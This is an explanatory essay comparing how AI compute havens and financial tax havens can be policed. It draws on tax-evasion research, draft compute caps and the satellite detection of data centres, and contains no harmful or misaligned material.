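# Are AI Compute Havens Easier to Police than Financial Havens?

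## What is a compute haven, and why compare it with a tax haven?

Artificial intelligence runs on computing power, or compute. Companies train the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and several groups of researchers have proposed international limits on how much compute anyone may use for this. A state's rules mostly stop at its border, which would be a problem for these limits as it already is for tax authorities. If only some states cap AI training, a developer can move the work to a state without a cap. Its staff may not have to move, because most developers rent their chips and use them over the internet.

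A compute haven is a jurisdiction where developers can use AI compute free of limits that apply elsewhere. A financial haven, commonly called a tax haven, is a jurisdiction whose low taxes or secrecy let foreigners escape their home country's tax or disclosure rules.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the general problem as a game. A government decides whether to regulate what technology companies do on its territory. The companies then either adapt their products or try regulatory arbitrage, which means exploiting differences between countries' rules. The government can tolerate some evasion or extend its rules across borders. The game can end in compliance, successful evasion, companies leaving the country, or no regulation.

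That last outcome is the one that worries MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI). Countries may refuse to join a halt if they expect less cautious countries to overtake them. Members of an agreement could also cheat by placing research in unmonitored countries, and researchers could emigrate. Firms could lobby their governments to stay out because competitors outside the agreement could undercut them. So whether anyone can police a haven matters even before there is an agreement to evade.

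### The units, and the limits on offer

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the number format common in AI training. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one task. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute used in a training run or contained in one cluster. A non-party is a state that has not joined an agreement and has no obligations under it. Some non-parties are compute havens, but the categories differ, because a non-party with no chips would be useless as a haven and a state that signs an agreement but ignores violations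 would serve well as one.

No global compute cap is in force. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). By mid-September, President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), but that agreement doesn't address the scale of training.

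So far, international agreements to limit AI compute exist only as drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strictest, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft compares such a cluster to one a well-funded university lab might own. Companies have already trained models above the proposed limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by 2025 some 30 models had passed 10^25. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale the danger starts and because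 developers get more capability out of the same compute every year. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Other drafts set thresholds up to a thousand times higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares three of them. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, and the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would ban it above 10^27. The latter two also limit the speed of a cluster. The table converts those speed limits into numbers of H100s. It also shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each training threshold at 30 per cent of their top speed, since real training runs fall well short of the maximum.

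| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above | Ban on clusters above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the training ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | none | 4 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | 39 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s | almost 11 years |
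| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s | almost 11 years |

These differences matter for havens because the stricter the cap, the smaller the haven that can defeat it. To break a ban at 10^27 FLOP within about a year, a developer would need a haven with room for about 100,000 H100s. To break a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need only 1,000 H100s running for less than six weeks. A site that size draws perhaps 1 megawatt, and below about 10 megawatts outsiders can no longer reliably tell a data centre from an ordinary building. Any claim that compute havens are easy to police therefore needs to specify the cap.

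### Why compute looks easy to police

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of the argument. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, asked which ingredient of AI a government could control in practice. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute has four properties that make it the best ingredient to target.

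The compute needed for frontier training is detectable. In 2024, a cluster fit for this work held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. It sat in a building the size of several football fields that could cost billions of dollars and needed permits and a power allocation. Sites have grown since. Grimm's *Building liberal compute* lists two campuses, one belonging to Meta and one in the United Arab Emirates, that are each planned to reach 5 gigawatts, on the order of a hundred times the power of the 2024 cluster.

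Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one user occupies the chip, nobody else can use the same computing power. Access to an algorithm can't be controlled this way once it is public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Third, compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, look up what each can do, and check the total against the power supply and cooling.

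Finally, few firms can make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the circuits, it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A control on these chips would also leave nearly all other computing unaffected, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022.

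The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, repeats much of this and starts from another premise, that compute is necessary. The amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If that continues, a haven for frontier AI will have to keep growing to stay useful. It would also start from a small base. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the biggest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on clusters this year.

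Sastry and colleagues were comparing compute with data, algorithms and talent. Only some of the four properties also distinguish compute from money. Money is at least as quantifiable as chips, and it is excludable too, since a bank can freeze an account about as easily as a data centre can cut off a customer. But a deposit doesn't need a large site with a heavy power supply, and no single supplier provides the world's bank accounts. If compute havens are easier to police than financial ones, it must be because their sites are large and their chips come from few suppliers.

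Critics raise three main objections. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also keeps falling, by a factor of about three a year according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Finally, a willing host government (the government of the territory where the data centre stands) can shield a site even if it is visible to everyone.

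### An early sceptic

In *Offshore*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) made the comparison with finance early and reached the opposite conclusion. He starts with the kind of structure that offshore lawyers build, in which a trust in Liechtenstein owns a company in Jersey, which controls shell companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a Miami apartment for a Russian oligarch. In his AI version, a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with misinformation sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys training data where privacy law is weak, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey.

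Generating propaganda takes far less compute than training a frontier model, and Sastry and colleagues never claimed that small jobs were easy to police, so this example doesn't count against their argument. It is still relevant to large jobs, because finding the data centre in Brazil, the only physical part of the scheme, would tell an investigator very little about who was behind the work.

His other example, merchant shipping, is better. Large merchant ships are easy to track, but a disproportionate number of them sail under the flags of Panama and Liberia, which profit from letting owners avoid costly safety rules, taxes and labour standards. Nussbaum infers that if owners can do this with ships, AI must be even harder to control, since he counts it among "virtual and digital assets". For frontier training that inference looks wrong, because a data centre has much more in common with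 a ship than with a bank balance, and unlike a ship it cannot move. But shipping is still a counterexample to the idea that authorities can police whatever they can see.

### Four tasks

Policing a haven involves four tasks: finding the site, identifying the user and the use, stopping relocation and resupply, and compelling change. Each depends on different facts, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one task.

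Finding a compute haven's site depends on physical traces such as heat, power lines and cooling equipment, so bulky AI hardware is clearly easier to find than money.

Identifying the user and the use depends on records, and the physical bulk of a data centre hardly helps. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that locating a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. The end user, meaning the person or firm whose work runs on the chips, may be a tenant in another country. Finance has the same problem with the beneficial owner, the person who really owns an account whatever name is on the papers. Banks have long had rules for identifying these owners, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out compute copy the banks' identity checks.

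Stopping relocation and resupply depends on how fast the asset moves and who can replace it. For compute, this means controlling the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to non-parties altogether, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar non-proliferation regime that builds on existing export controls.

Whether other states can compel a haven to change depends on what the host government gains from it and what those states can threaten or offer. A larger data center does not make the host weaker, and may well make it stronger if the site brings in a great deal of money.

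Researchers on verification already divide the problem in similar ways. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking that declared work follows the rules from checking that no undeclared work is happening, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and detecting hidden capacity, and they find that detection is the first of the three to become unreliable as sites shrink. Their paper stops at discovery, however, and leaves out both the response to a violation and any friction over law or sovereignty, which make up most of what it takes to compel change.

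An advantage on one task can therefore fail to carry over to the next. Everyone may know where a data centre is and still have no means of closing it. In finance, satellites can't photograph foreign accounts, but tax authorities now receive yearly reports on them. Success on one task can also make up for weakness on another. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips reach hidden sites, inspectors have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement starts.

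The two kinds of haven also differ in how much failed enforcement the world can tolerate. A tax authority that recovers most of the revenue it was losing has done well, and it can pursue the rest next year. MIRI holds that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. On that view, policing compute havens could be much easier than policing tax havens and still fall short. Someone who fears a gradual loss of safety standards more than a sudden catastrophe can accept a few violations.

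## How were financial havens policed, and how far did it work?

For a long time tax authorities recovered very little of the tax they lost to financial havens. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that households failed to report 90 to 95 per cent of their offshore financial wealth around 2007. US Senate investigators found that American customers of the Swiss banks UBS and Credit Suisse had not declared 85 to 95 per cent of their accounts. By 2022 the share of offshore wealth escaping tax had fallen to about a quarter. This large improvement is evidence against the idea that money is hard to police because nobody can see it.

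### What a haven hides

Suppose a French resident holds American shares through an account at a Swiss bank. French statisticians learn about foreign assets by surveying French banks and companies, so they miss these shares. Swiss statisticians correctly leave them out because the owner isn't Swiss. American statisticians do count them as a liability, because a foreigner owns them. When economists add up every country's records, they therefore find more liabilities than assets.

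The economist Gabriel Zucman used this gap in 2013 to estimate how much financial wealth households keep offshore. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) extends his series. It uses Swiss central bank data and figures on foreigners' deposits from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, to work out where the wealth is held and which countries it comes from.

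The method needs many adjustments. China and the Gulf oil exporters, for instance, don't report all the foreign securities that their central banks and state funds hold, so Faye and colleagues have to estimate the missing holdings to avoid counting them as private wealth. The result for a single country can be far off. Faye and colleagues put Argentine offshore wealth at 6 per cent of GDP, but Argentines declared nearly 15 per cent in a 2016 tax amnesty (though the amnesty may have covered some kinds of asset that the estimate leaves out). Still, anyone willing to do the work could estimate the order of magnitude from official statistics years before the havens began to report on their customers.

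*Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026) describes two legal arrangements that kept account holders' names secret. Some havens made it illegal for banks to give customer information to anyone, including the local tax office. Others refused to sign agreements to share information with foreign governments. In both cases, a foreign tax office that knew its country's residents had billions in a haven had no way of learning which residents they were.

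Shell companies, which own assets but do no real business, hide the beneficial owner even from someone who can read the name on the account. They were also easy to use. In 2005, under an EU law called the Savings Directive, Swiss banks began to withhold tax on interest they paid to EU residents, but accounts in the name of a company were exempt. That year Europeans' deposits in Switzerland dropped sharply, and deposits there belonging to owners in other financial centres rose by a matching amount. Faye and colleagues conclude that many of these accounts still belonged to Europeans, who had put them in the names of shell companies. The owners could do this without moving their money to another bank.

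In 2009 the G20 group of large economies pressed havens to sign treaties that required them to answer questions about particular taxpayers. But a tax office had to suspect somebody before it could ask, and it didn't know whom to suspect. Johannesen and colleagues report that the treaties had little effect on compliance. Amnesties for people who came forward brought only modest gains.

### How governments got the names

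Before automatic reporting, some of the best information came from leaks. Whistleblowers passed on customer files from HSBC's Swiss bank, and in April 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, files from a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies for clients around the world. Researchers working with the Scandinavian tax authorities matched the HSBC files and amnesty records to tax returns and found that the richest 0.01 per cent of households owned about half of Scandinavian offshore wealth. In early cases where authorities could compare a bank's customer list with their own records, owners had disclosed about one account in ten.

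A leak can reveal who is behind a shell company, which deposit statistics can't do. Some governments have thought this valuable enough to buy leaked data. But a leak covers one bank or law firm up to a certain date, and a tax office can't plan on an employee risking another leak.

The United States gets the names of Americans with foreign accounts every year through the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which puts pressure on banks instead of waiting for the haven's government to act. Congress passed it in 2010 and it took effect in 2014. It requires banks all over the world to search their customers for Americans and report those customers' accounts. If a bank refuses, anyone in the United States who pays it dividends or interest must withhold 30 per cent as tax, even on investments the bank holds for customers with no connection to the United States. A bank with a few American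 tax evaders therefore had to choose between their business and normal access to American financial markets, and most banks readily chose access.

A banker who obeyed FATCA might still be breaking secrecy law at home. The US government therefore signed agreements with other governments, which then let the information through. In most countries, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In some, they report directly to the IRS.

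Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange of information, under which each jurisdiction reports foreigners' accounts to their home countries every year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote the rules, known as the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Exchanges began in 2017. By October 2022 more than 110 jurisdictions, including the main offshore centres, applied the standard and had concluded over 4,900 bilateral agreements to exchange data.

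If a German has an account in Singapore, for example, the bank must establish that the customer is resident in Germany for tax purposes. Every year, it sends the Singapore tax authority the customer's name, address and tax number, the account balance, and the interest, dividends and sale proceeds the customer received. Singapore passes the report to Germany, where officials match it to a taxpayer and can compare it with what that person declared.

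If the account belongs to a holding company, the bank has to identify the person behind the company. The report goes to that person's country as well as the company's. This closes the loophole that Europeans used in 2005. But the bank needn't identify the person behind a company that runs an active business, and it needn't report accounts held by listed companies or financial institutions at all.

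The CRS has no equivalent of FATCA's withholding tax. German officials can audit a German bank, but for a bank in Singapore they depend on the Singapore regulator, which collects no extra tax by being strict. Penalties for breaking the rules range from $762 to $2.5 billion depending on the country. Some reports also arrive with a missing or wrong tax number, and on average the receiving countries can match only about 80 per cent of all reports to a taxpayer.

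### How much evasion stopped?

Owners mostly kept their wealth offshore. Oxfam's *Panama Paper stat* (2026) uses Zucman's method to put the total at $13.25 trillion in 2023, or 12.48 per cent of world GDP. The share has stayed around 10 per cent since 2001, with no clear trend. People have legal reasons to bank abroad, such as access to investments they can't buy at home, and Faye and colleagues infer from this stability that tax evasion can't be the main motive any more. But they allow that the new rules may instead still be too patchy to make people move their money.

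The share of the wealth that escapes tax has changed. Banks reported about $12 trillion under the CRS for 2021. Zucman's method gives about the same figure for the participating countries, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the reporting is complete. In Danish data for 2018, the accounts that foreign banks reported were worth about 15 per cent of GDP, but those owned by households were worth only 4 to 5 per cent of GDP. Much of the rest belonged to ordinary companies, and officials couldn't link most of the remainder to any particular owner.

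Researchers on the same Danish project tested for missing reports by looking for households that had moved money to or from the same foreign account of their own in two consecutive years. Such a household must have had the account at the end of the first year, so a report should have arrived. In about 30 per cent of cases, none did.

Alstadsæter and colleagues base their world estimate on this figure. They assume that 30 per cent of offshore wealth goes unreported everywhere, then vary the shares of unreported and reported wealth that escape tax.

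| Scenario | Unreported wealth that escapes tax | Reported wealth that escapes tax | Share of all offshore wealth untaxed | Untaxed wealth as share of world GDP, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% | 1.8% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% | 3.2% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% | 4.4% |

The widely quoted claim that offshore evasion has fallen by a factor of about three comes from the central scenario, which takes one small, well-administered country as a guide to the world and assumes that people whose banks don't report them cheat as often as everyone did before. Evasion also falls under the other assumptions in the table, but by a factor of about six or about two and a half. Faye and colleagues cite an estimate from Danish data that only 17 per cent of Danes' foreign wealth is still hidden, which is near the optimistic end. Oxfam suspects that the true figure is nearer the pessimistic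 end, but uses the central scenario for its estimate of $3.55 trillion in untaxed wealth in 2024.

#### Norway

Norwegian data allow a more direct test of whether reporting deters people. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who become rich still start sending money to havens. It links Norway's register of all transfers between Norwegian and foreign bank accounts to tax returns and a register of company shareholders, and compares 2006–2012 with 2013–2019, using the G20's 2013 commitment as the dividing line.

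Only about 800 Norwegian households a year sent more than 100,000 kroner (somewhat over $10,000) to havens. The researchers followed the same households as they moved up and down the wealth distribution, so that lasting differences between rich and poor families would not distort the result. In the earlier period, moving from the middle of the distribution to the top 0.1 per cent raised a household's chance of making a large transfer to a haven in a given year by almost 0.4 percentage points, about a thirtyfold increase. In the later period, the same move raised the chance by only about 0.05 points, roughly a threefold increase. Transfers to other countries rose with wealth as steeply in the later period as in the earlier one, so rich Norwegians had not become less inclined to send money abroad in general.

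Norway taxes its residents on their worldwide income and wealth, so an honest transfer to a Swiss account should not change the tax they pay or the wealth they report. Before 2013, households that made a large transfer to a haven went on to pay about 7 per cent less tax, and the financial wealth they reported fell by 19 per cent. Their wages barely changed, so retirement or job loss is an unlikely explanation. After 2013, tax and reported wealth each fell by less than 1 per cent, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few households, however, the later data are still consistent with a drop in tax of around 5 per cent, so some evasion may well have continued.

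Evaders do not seem to have simply switched to sending the money through companies. Households that grew rich after 2013 were less likely than those that grew rich earlier to use a holding company to send money to a haven. Moving to the top 0.1 per cent raised the yearly chance of such a transfer by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points earlier. The later group was much more likely to own a holding company, but that may be because holding companies also let Norwegians defer tax legally. This research design would miss money that never passes through a Norwegian bank, such as the proceeds of a business sold abroad, because the register would not record it.

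#### South Africa

Johannesen and colleagues studied South Africa, which has fewer resources for enforcement, using tax returns, audit records and reports on a million foreign accounts belonging to South Africans. The accounts held more than $80 billion, around 20 per cent of GDP and almost twice what economists had estimated from international statistics.

The reporting partly worked. South Africans had been declaring about $200 million a year in foreign financial income, and this rose to about $400 million and stayed there when exchange began in 2016 and 2017. But *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?* (2026), Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen's summary of their research, puts the income that foreign banks were reporting at about $800 million. About half of the income therefore remained undeclared, even though the tax office had the banks' reports.

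The audit records suggest why. Johannesen and colleagues compared taxpayers of similar age, domestic income and bank-reported foreign income, some of whom had declared the foreign income and some of whom had not. Failing to declare it raised the risk of an audit correction by only about 1 percentage point, from a base of around 10 per cent. The extra risk approached 5 points for the largest evaders, and the people who had started to declare foreign income were those with large amounts of it. Taxpayers who declared foreign income were more likely to be audited than those who hid it, perhaps because a declaration made their affairs look complicated. A tax office that systematically compared bank reports with tax returns would have audited those who hid it more often.

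So a tax authority can receive an account holder's name, account number and balance and still collect only half the tax it could. It is unclear how typical South Africa is. Many poorer countries don't receive the reports at all.

### Where the money could still go

In August 2009, France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information on request. In the following months, somebody taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing what to do about two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. According to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End Of Banking Secrecy?* (2012), the manager thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

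Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tracked deposits in havens as the G20's treaties came into force. They found that evaders who responded moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their home country instead of repatriating it. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe the relocation as modest and conclude that most evaders didn't react at all. That limited response reflects the weakness of the treaties as much as the mobility of the money.

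Automatic exchange covers far more havens, so evaders have had to look for other kinds of gap. One is non-financial assets, since the CRS covers bank deposits and securities but not houses. Research cited in the 2023 report by Alstadsæter and colleagues suggests that owners may have converted about a quarter of the wealth they formerly held in offshore financial assets into property. Dubai and London have been popular places to buy. The Norwegian results are somewhat reassuring, because the bank register records transfers to havens whatever the sender then buys, and those transfers fell too. But the register would not count a transfer to London or Dubai as a transfer to a haven.

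Several countries also sell citizenship or residence, and an evader who presents the new papers may cause the bank to send its report to the wrong government. Other evaders set up their own shell bank, which is then responsible for reporting on them.

Some states remain outside the standard, so a bank in Zurich may report its German customers but not a customer from one of those states. In *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, a note for the International Tax Observatory, Godar and Vergara (2026) calculate how much of each region's offshore wealth some form of automatic exchange could cover. It could cover nearly all the offshore wealth of residents of North America, Europe and Central Asia, but 48 per cent lies outside for the Middle East and North Africa, and 37 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa. These gaps arise mostly because the owners' home countries don't take part. Joining is expensive,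 and a country must meet demanding data-protection standards before others will send it anything.

The United States is a different sort of gap, since it is itself a large financial centre. It receives data from the whole world under FATCA, but it hasn't joined the CRS and sends only limited information back, to countries with a reciprocal agreement. American banks also don't have to identify or report the beneficial owner when an account belongs to a company or other legal entity. Latin Americans keep 44 per cent of their offshore wealth in the United States. On paper, automatic exchange covers 76 per cent of the region's offshore wealth, but Godar and Vergara calculate that it covers 44 per cent if wealth in American accounts in fact stays secret.

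### The last haven

Closing havens one after another gives the remaining ones more reason to stay open, as Elsayyad and Konrad (2012) were the first to work out in *Fighting multiple tax havens*. Havens compete for customers, which keeps their fees down. When some of them close, the rest can charge more, so they have more to lose by closing.

Elsayyad and Konrad's *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (2010), the working paper that preceded the article, contains the mathematics. The model has one high-tax country and two havens. Some investors never go abroad, some will use only one particular haven, perhaps because they speak the language, and the rest go wherever the fee is lowest. The high-tax country can offer to pay either haven to shut down.

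Suppose investors own 100 units of capital and there are two havens. Of the 100 units, 60 never leave the country, 10 will go only to the first haven, 10 will go only to the second, and 20 will go to whichever is cheaper. The highest tax the country can impose is 10 per cent, so neither haven can charge more than that. Each haven can always earn 1 unit by charging 10 per cent on the capital that will go only to it. While both are open, competition for the 20 mobile units lowers fees so much that neither earns more than 1 unit on average. If one closes, the other gets its own 10 units and all 20 mobile ones, charges 10 per cent, and earns 3.

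Now suppose the country buys out the havens one at a time. The first accepts 1, but the second is then a monopolist and demands 3. The total of 4 equals the extra tax the country would collect by bringing back all 40 units, and its investors lose the low fees they had before, so buying out both havens isn't worth it. Closing only one haven would also leave the country worse off than doing nothing, since the extra tax only covers the buyout and the remaining haven raises its fees.

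The country can avoid this by offering to pay both havens or neither. Then neither haven can hope to be the last one open, so each accepts 1, and the country spends 2 to gain 4. Where governments can't make a joint offer, Elsayyad and Konrad find it cheaper to start with the larger haven. The OECD's early agreements, however, were mainly with small havens.

The model leaves out a lot, including sanctions. Elsayyad and Konrad assume payments because they are simpler to analyse, and a threat that costs little to carry out could change the results considerably. Still, FATCA and the CRS look more like the joint offer than like the treaties of 2009, because they made the same demand of most of the world's banks within a few years. The clearest candidate for a surviving haven is the United States, whose share of the world's offshore wealth grew from 2 per cent in 2001 to 10 per cent in 2023. Faye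 and colleagues cite research that found deposits moving there from havens that had joined the CRS. But the share held in Hong Kong, which does report under the CRS, rose from 4 to 20 per cent over the same years. Much of that growth probably comes from newly rich people in Asia who want a banker nearby, so a growing share is weak evidence that a haven profits from secrecy.

### Anonymity, not invisibility

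The history of financial havens suggests that the invisibility of money was never the main difficulty in policing them. This matters for compute havens because people who expect them to be easier to police usually start from the fact that a data centre is visible, unlike a bank balance. Economists could estimate the total hidden in financial havens from outside while bank secrecy was still in force. FATCA and the CRS then cut evasion sharply by changing who had to give the owner's name to whom, although they made the money no easier to see and didn't much reduce the amount offshore.

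Property fits the usual comparison between financial and compute havens least well. A block of flats in Dubai is at least as easy to find as a data centre, but tax evaders still put money into property because no bank had to tell their home tax office who owned the flats. The people using the chips in a data centre may be as anonymous as those owners.

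## How large must a data centre be before outsiders can find it?

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A large one needs heavy equipment to bring in the electricity and remove the heat, and much of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A small one needs only the sort of equipment that a supermarket or an office block has. The detection floor is the size below which a data centre passes for an ordinary building.

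The best published estimate of the minimum size is about 10 megawatts (MW). The evidence for it is thin, and it concerns how small a data centre an analyst can recognise in a picture. Finding a data centre in a country that doesn't advertise it is harder.

### What shows on the outside

The research institute Epoch AI maps AI data centres for a public database. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where the site takes power from the grid.

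Cooling equipment is the most useful of these. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes topped with many small ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can identify most of the equipment in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but they need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to make out a chiller's fans.

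The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat a cooling unit can remove. Epoch AI worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from this Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow, which converts to almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, though it had used some of these figures to tune the model.

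Errors can be much bigger when an analyst mistakes one kind of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some large data centres, including those built to Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling equipment outside. A single building of this design can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. It is an exception to the rule that big sites are easy to spot, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

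Counting fans shows how much heat a site could shed, and a thermal camera can show whether it is shedding any. SatVu (2025), a British company that takes thermal images from space, published an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which working cooling systems and substations are visibly warmer than their surroundings. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel. But the Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and a bitcoin mine gives off as much heat as an AI cluster of the same power. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research.

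Substations give a rough idea of how much power a site can draw. In the United States they usually look like grey slabs covered in metal frames and cables. In China they are often indoors, and they may be in the United Arab Emirates too, because of the heat. Sharper images can also show the power lines leading to them, unless the cables run underground.

The Federation of American Scientists tried this on Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published a map listing one planned substation at 150 MW. Satellite images showed a second substation of about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's announcements support this. An estimate based on the cooling equipment was much less precise, between 200 and 500 MW.

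Construction makes a site easy to spot before any of this equipment arrives. The European Space Agency provides free images from its Sentinel-2 satellites, whose ten-metre pixels are too coarse to show fans but fine enough to show bare earth and new roofs. New images arrive every five days, according to *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training webinar.

Outsiders could follow the construction of one 100 MW data centre in Ajman more accurately from satellite images than from its owner's press releases. The Emirati company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it, and a sharper image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards there. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than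 three weeks earlier shows that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August, unless the company meant something else by "steel structures".

Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which gives anyone who checks regularly plenty of chances to notice one. The outside changes little after the roof goes on, and the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images much less useful for tracking work after that.

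Steady electricity demand can't be photographed, but it shows up in the power company's records. A data centre draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at some hours than at others. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously. So do bitcoin mines, of which US officials have identified 137, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Someone with the utility's records could list suspected data centres but would still have to visit the sites to check.

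The signs also differ in how much the host government has to cooperate.

| Evidence | How outsiders get it | What they need from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment, generators, substations | Sharp satellite images | Nothing |
| Waste heat | Thermal satellite images | Nothing |
| Construction | Free or commercial satellite images | Nothing |
| Closer views of the same equipment | Drones and aircraft | Permission to fly |
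| Steady electricity demand | Utility records | The utility's cooperation |
| Planned capacity, number of generators | Building and air-quality permits | A government that publishes permits |
| Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Sensors on the ground | Access to the neighbourhood |

Ground sensors are useful for confirming a suspected site, but not for searching a whole country. Internet traffic is even less useful, because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building.

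Permission to fly over a data centre proved useful in Memphis. In 2024 xAI could get permits for only 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus. By April 2025, campaigners had hired an aeroplane and photographed 35. People complained, and xAI began to dismantle the extra ones. Satellite images could also have shown the turbines, and no host can refuse those. This is an advantage over finance, where outsiders could not pick out a single account.

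### How the signs fade as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten follow these signs down through smaller and smaller sites, counting about 1 MW for every 1,000 H100-equivalents.

A 10 MW data centre fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. It sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In America, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore odd enough to attract an analyst's attention.

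Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW data centre use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, and the same kind of chiller sits on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole data centre fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Sharper photographs don't help at this size because the exterior has no distinctive features.

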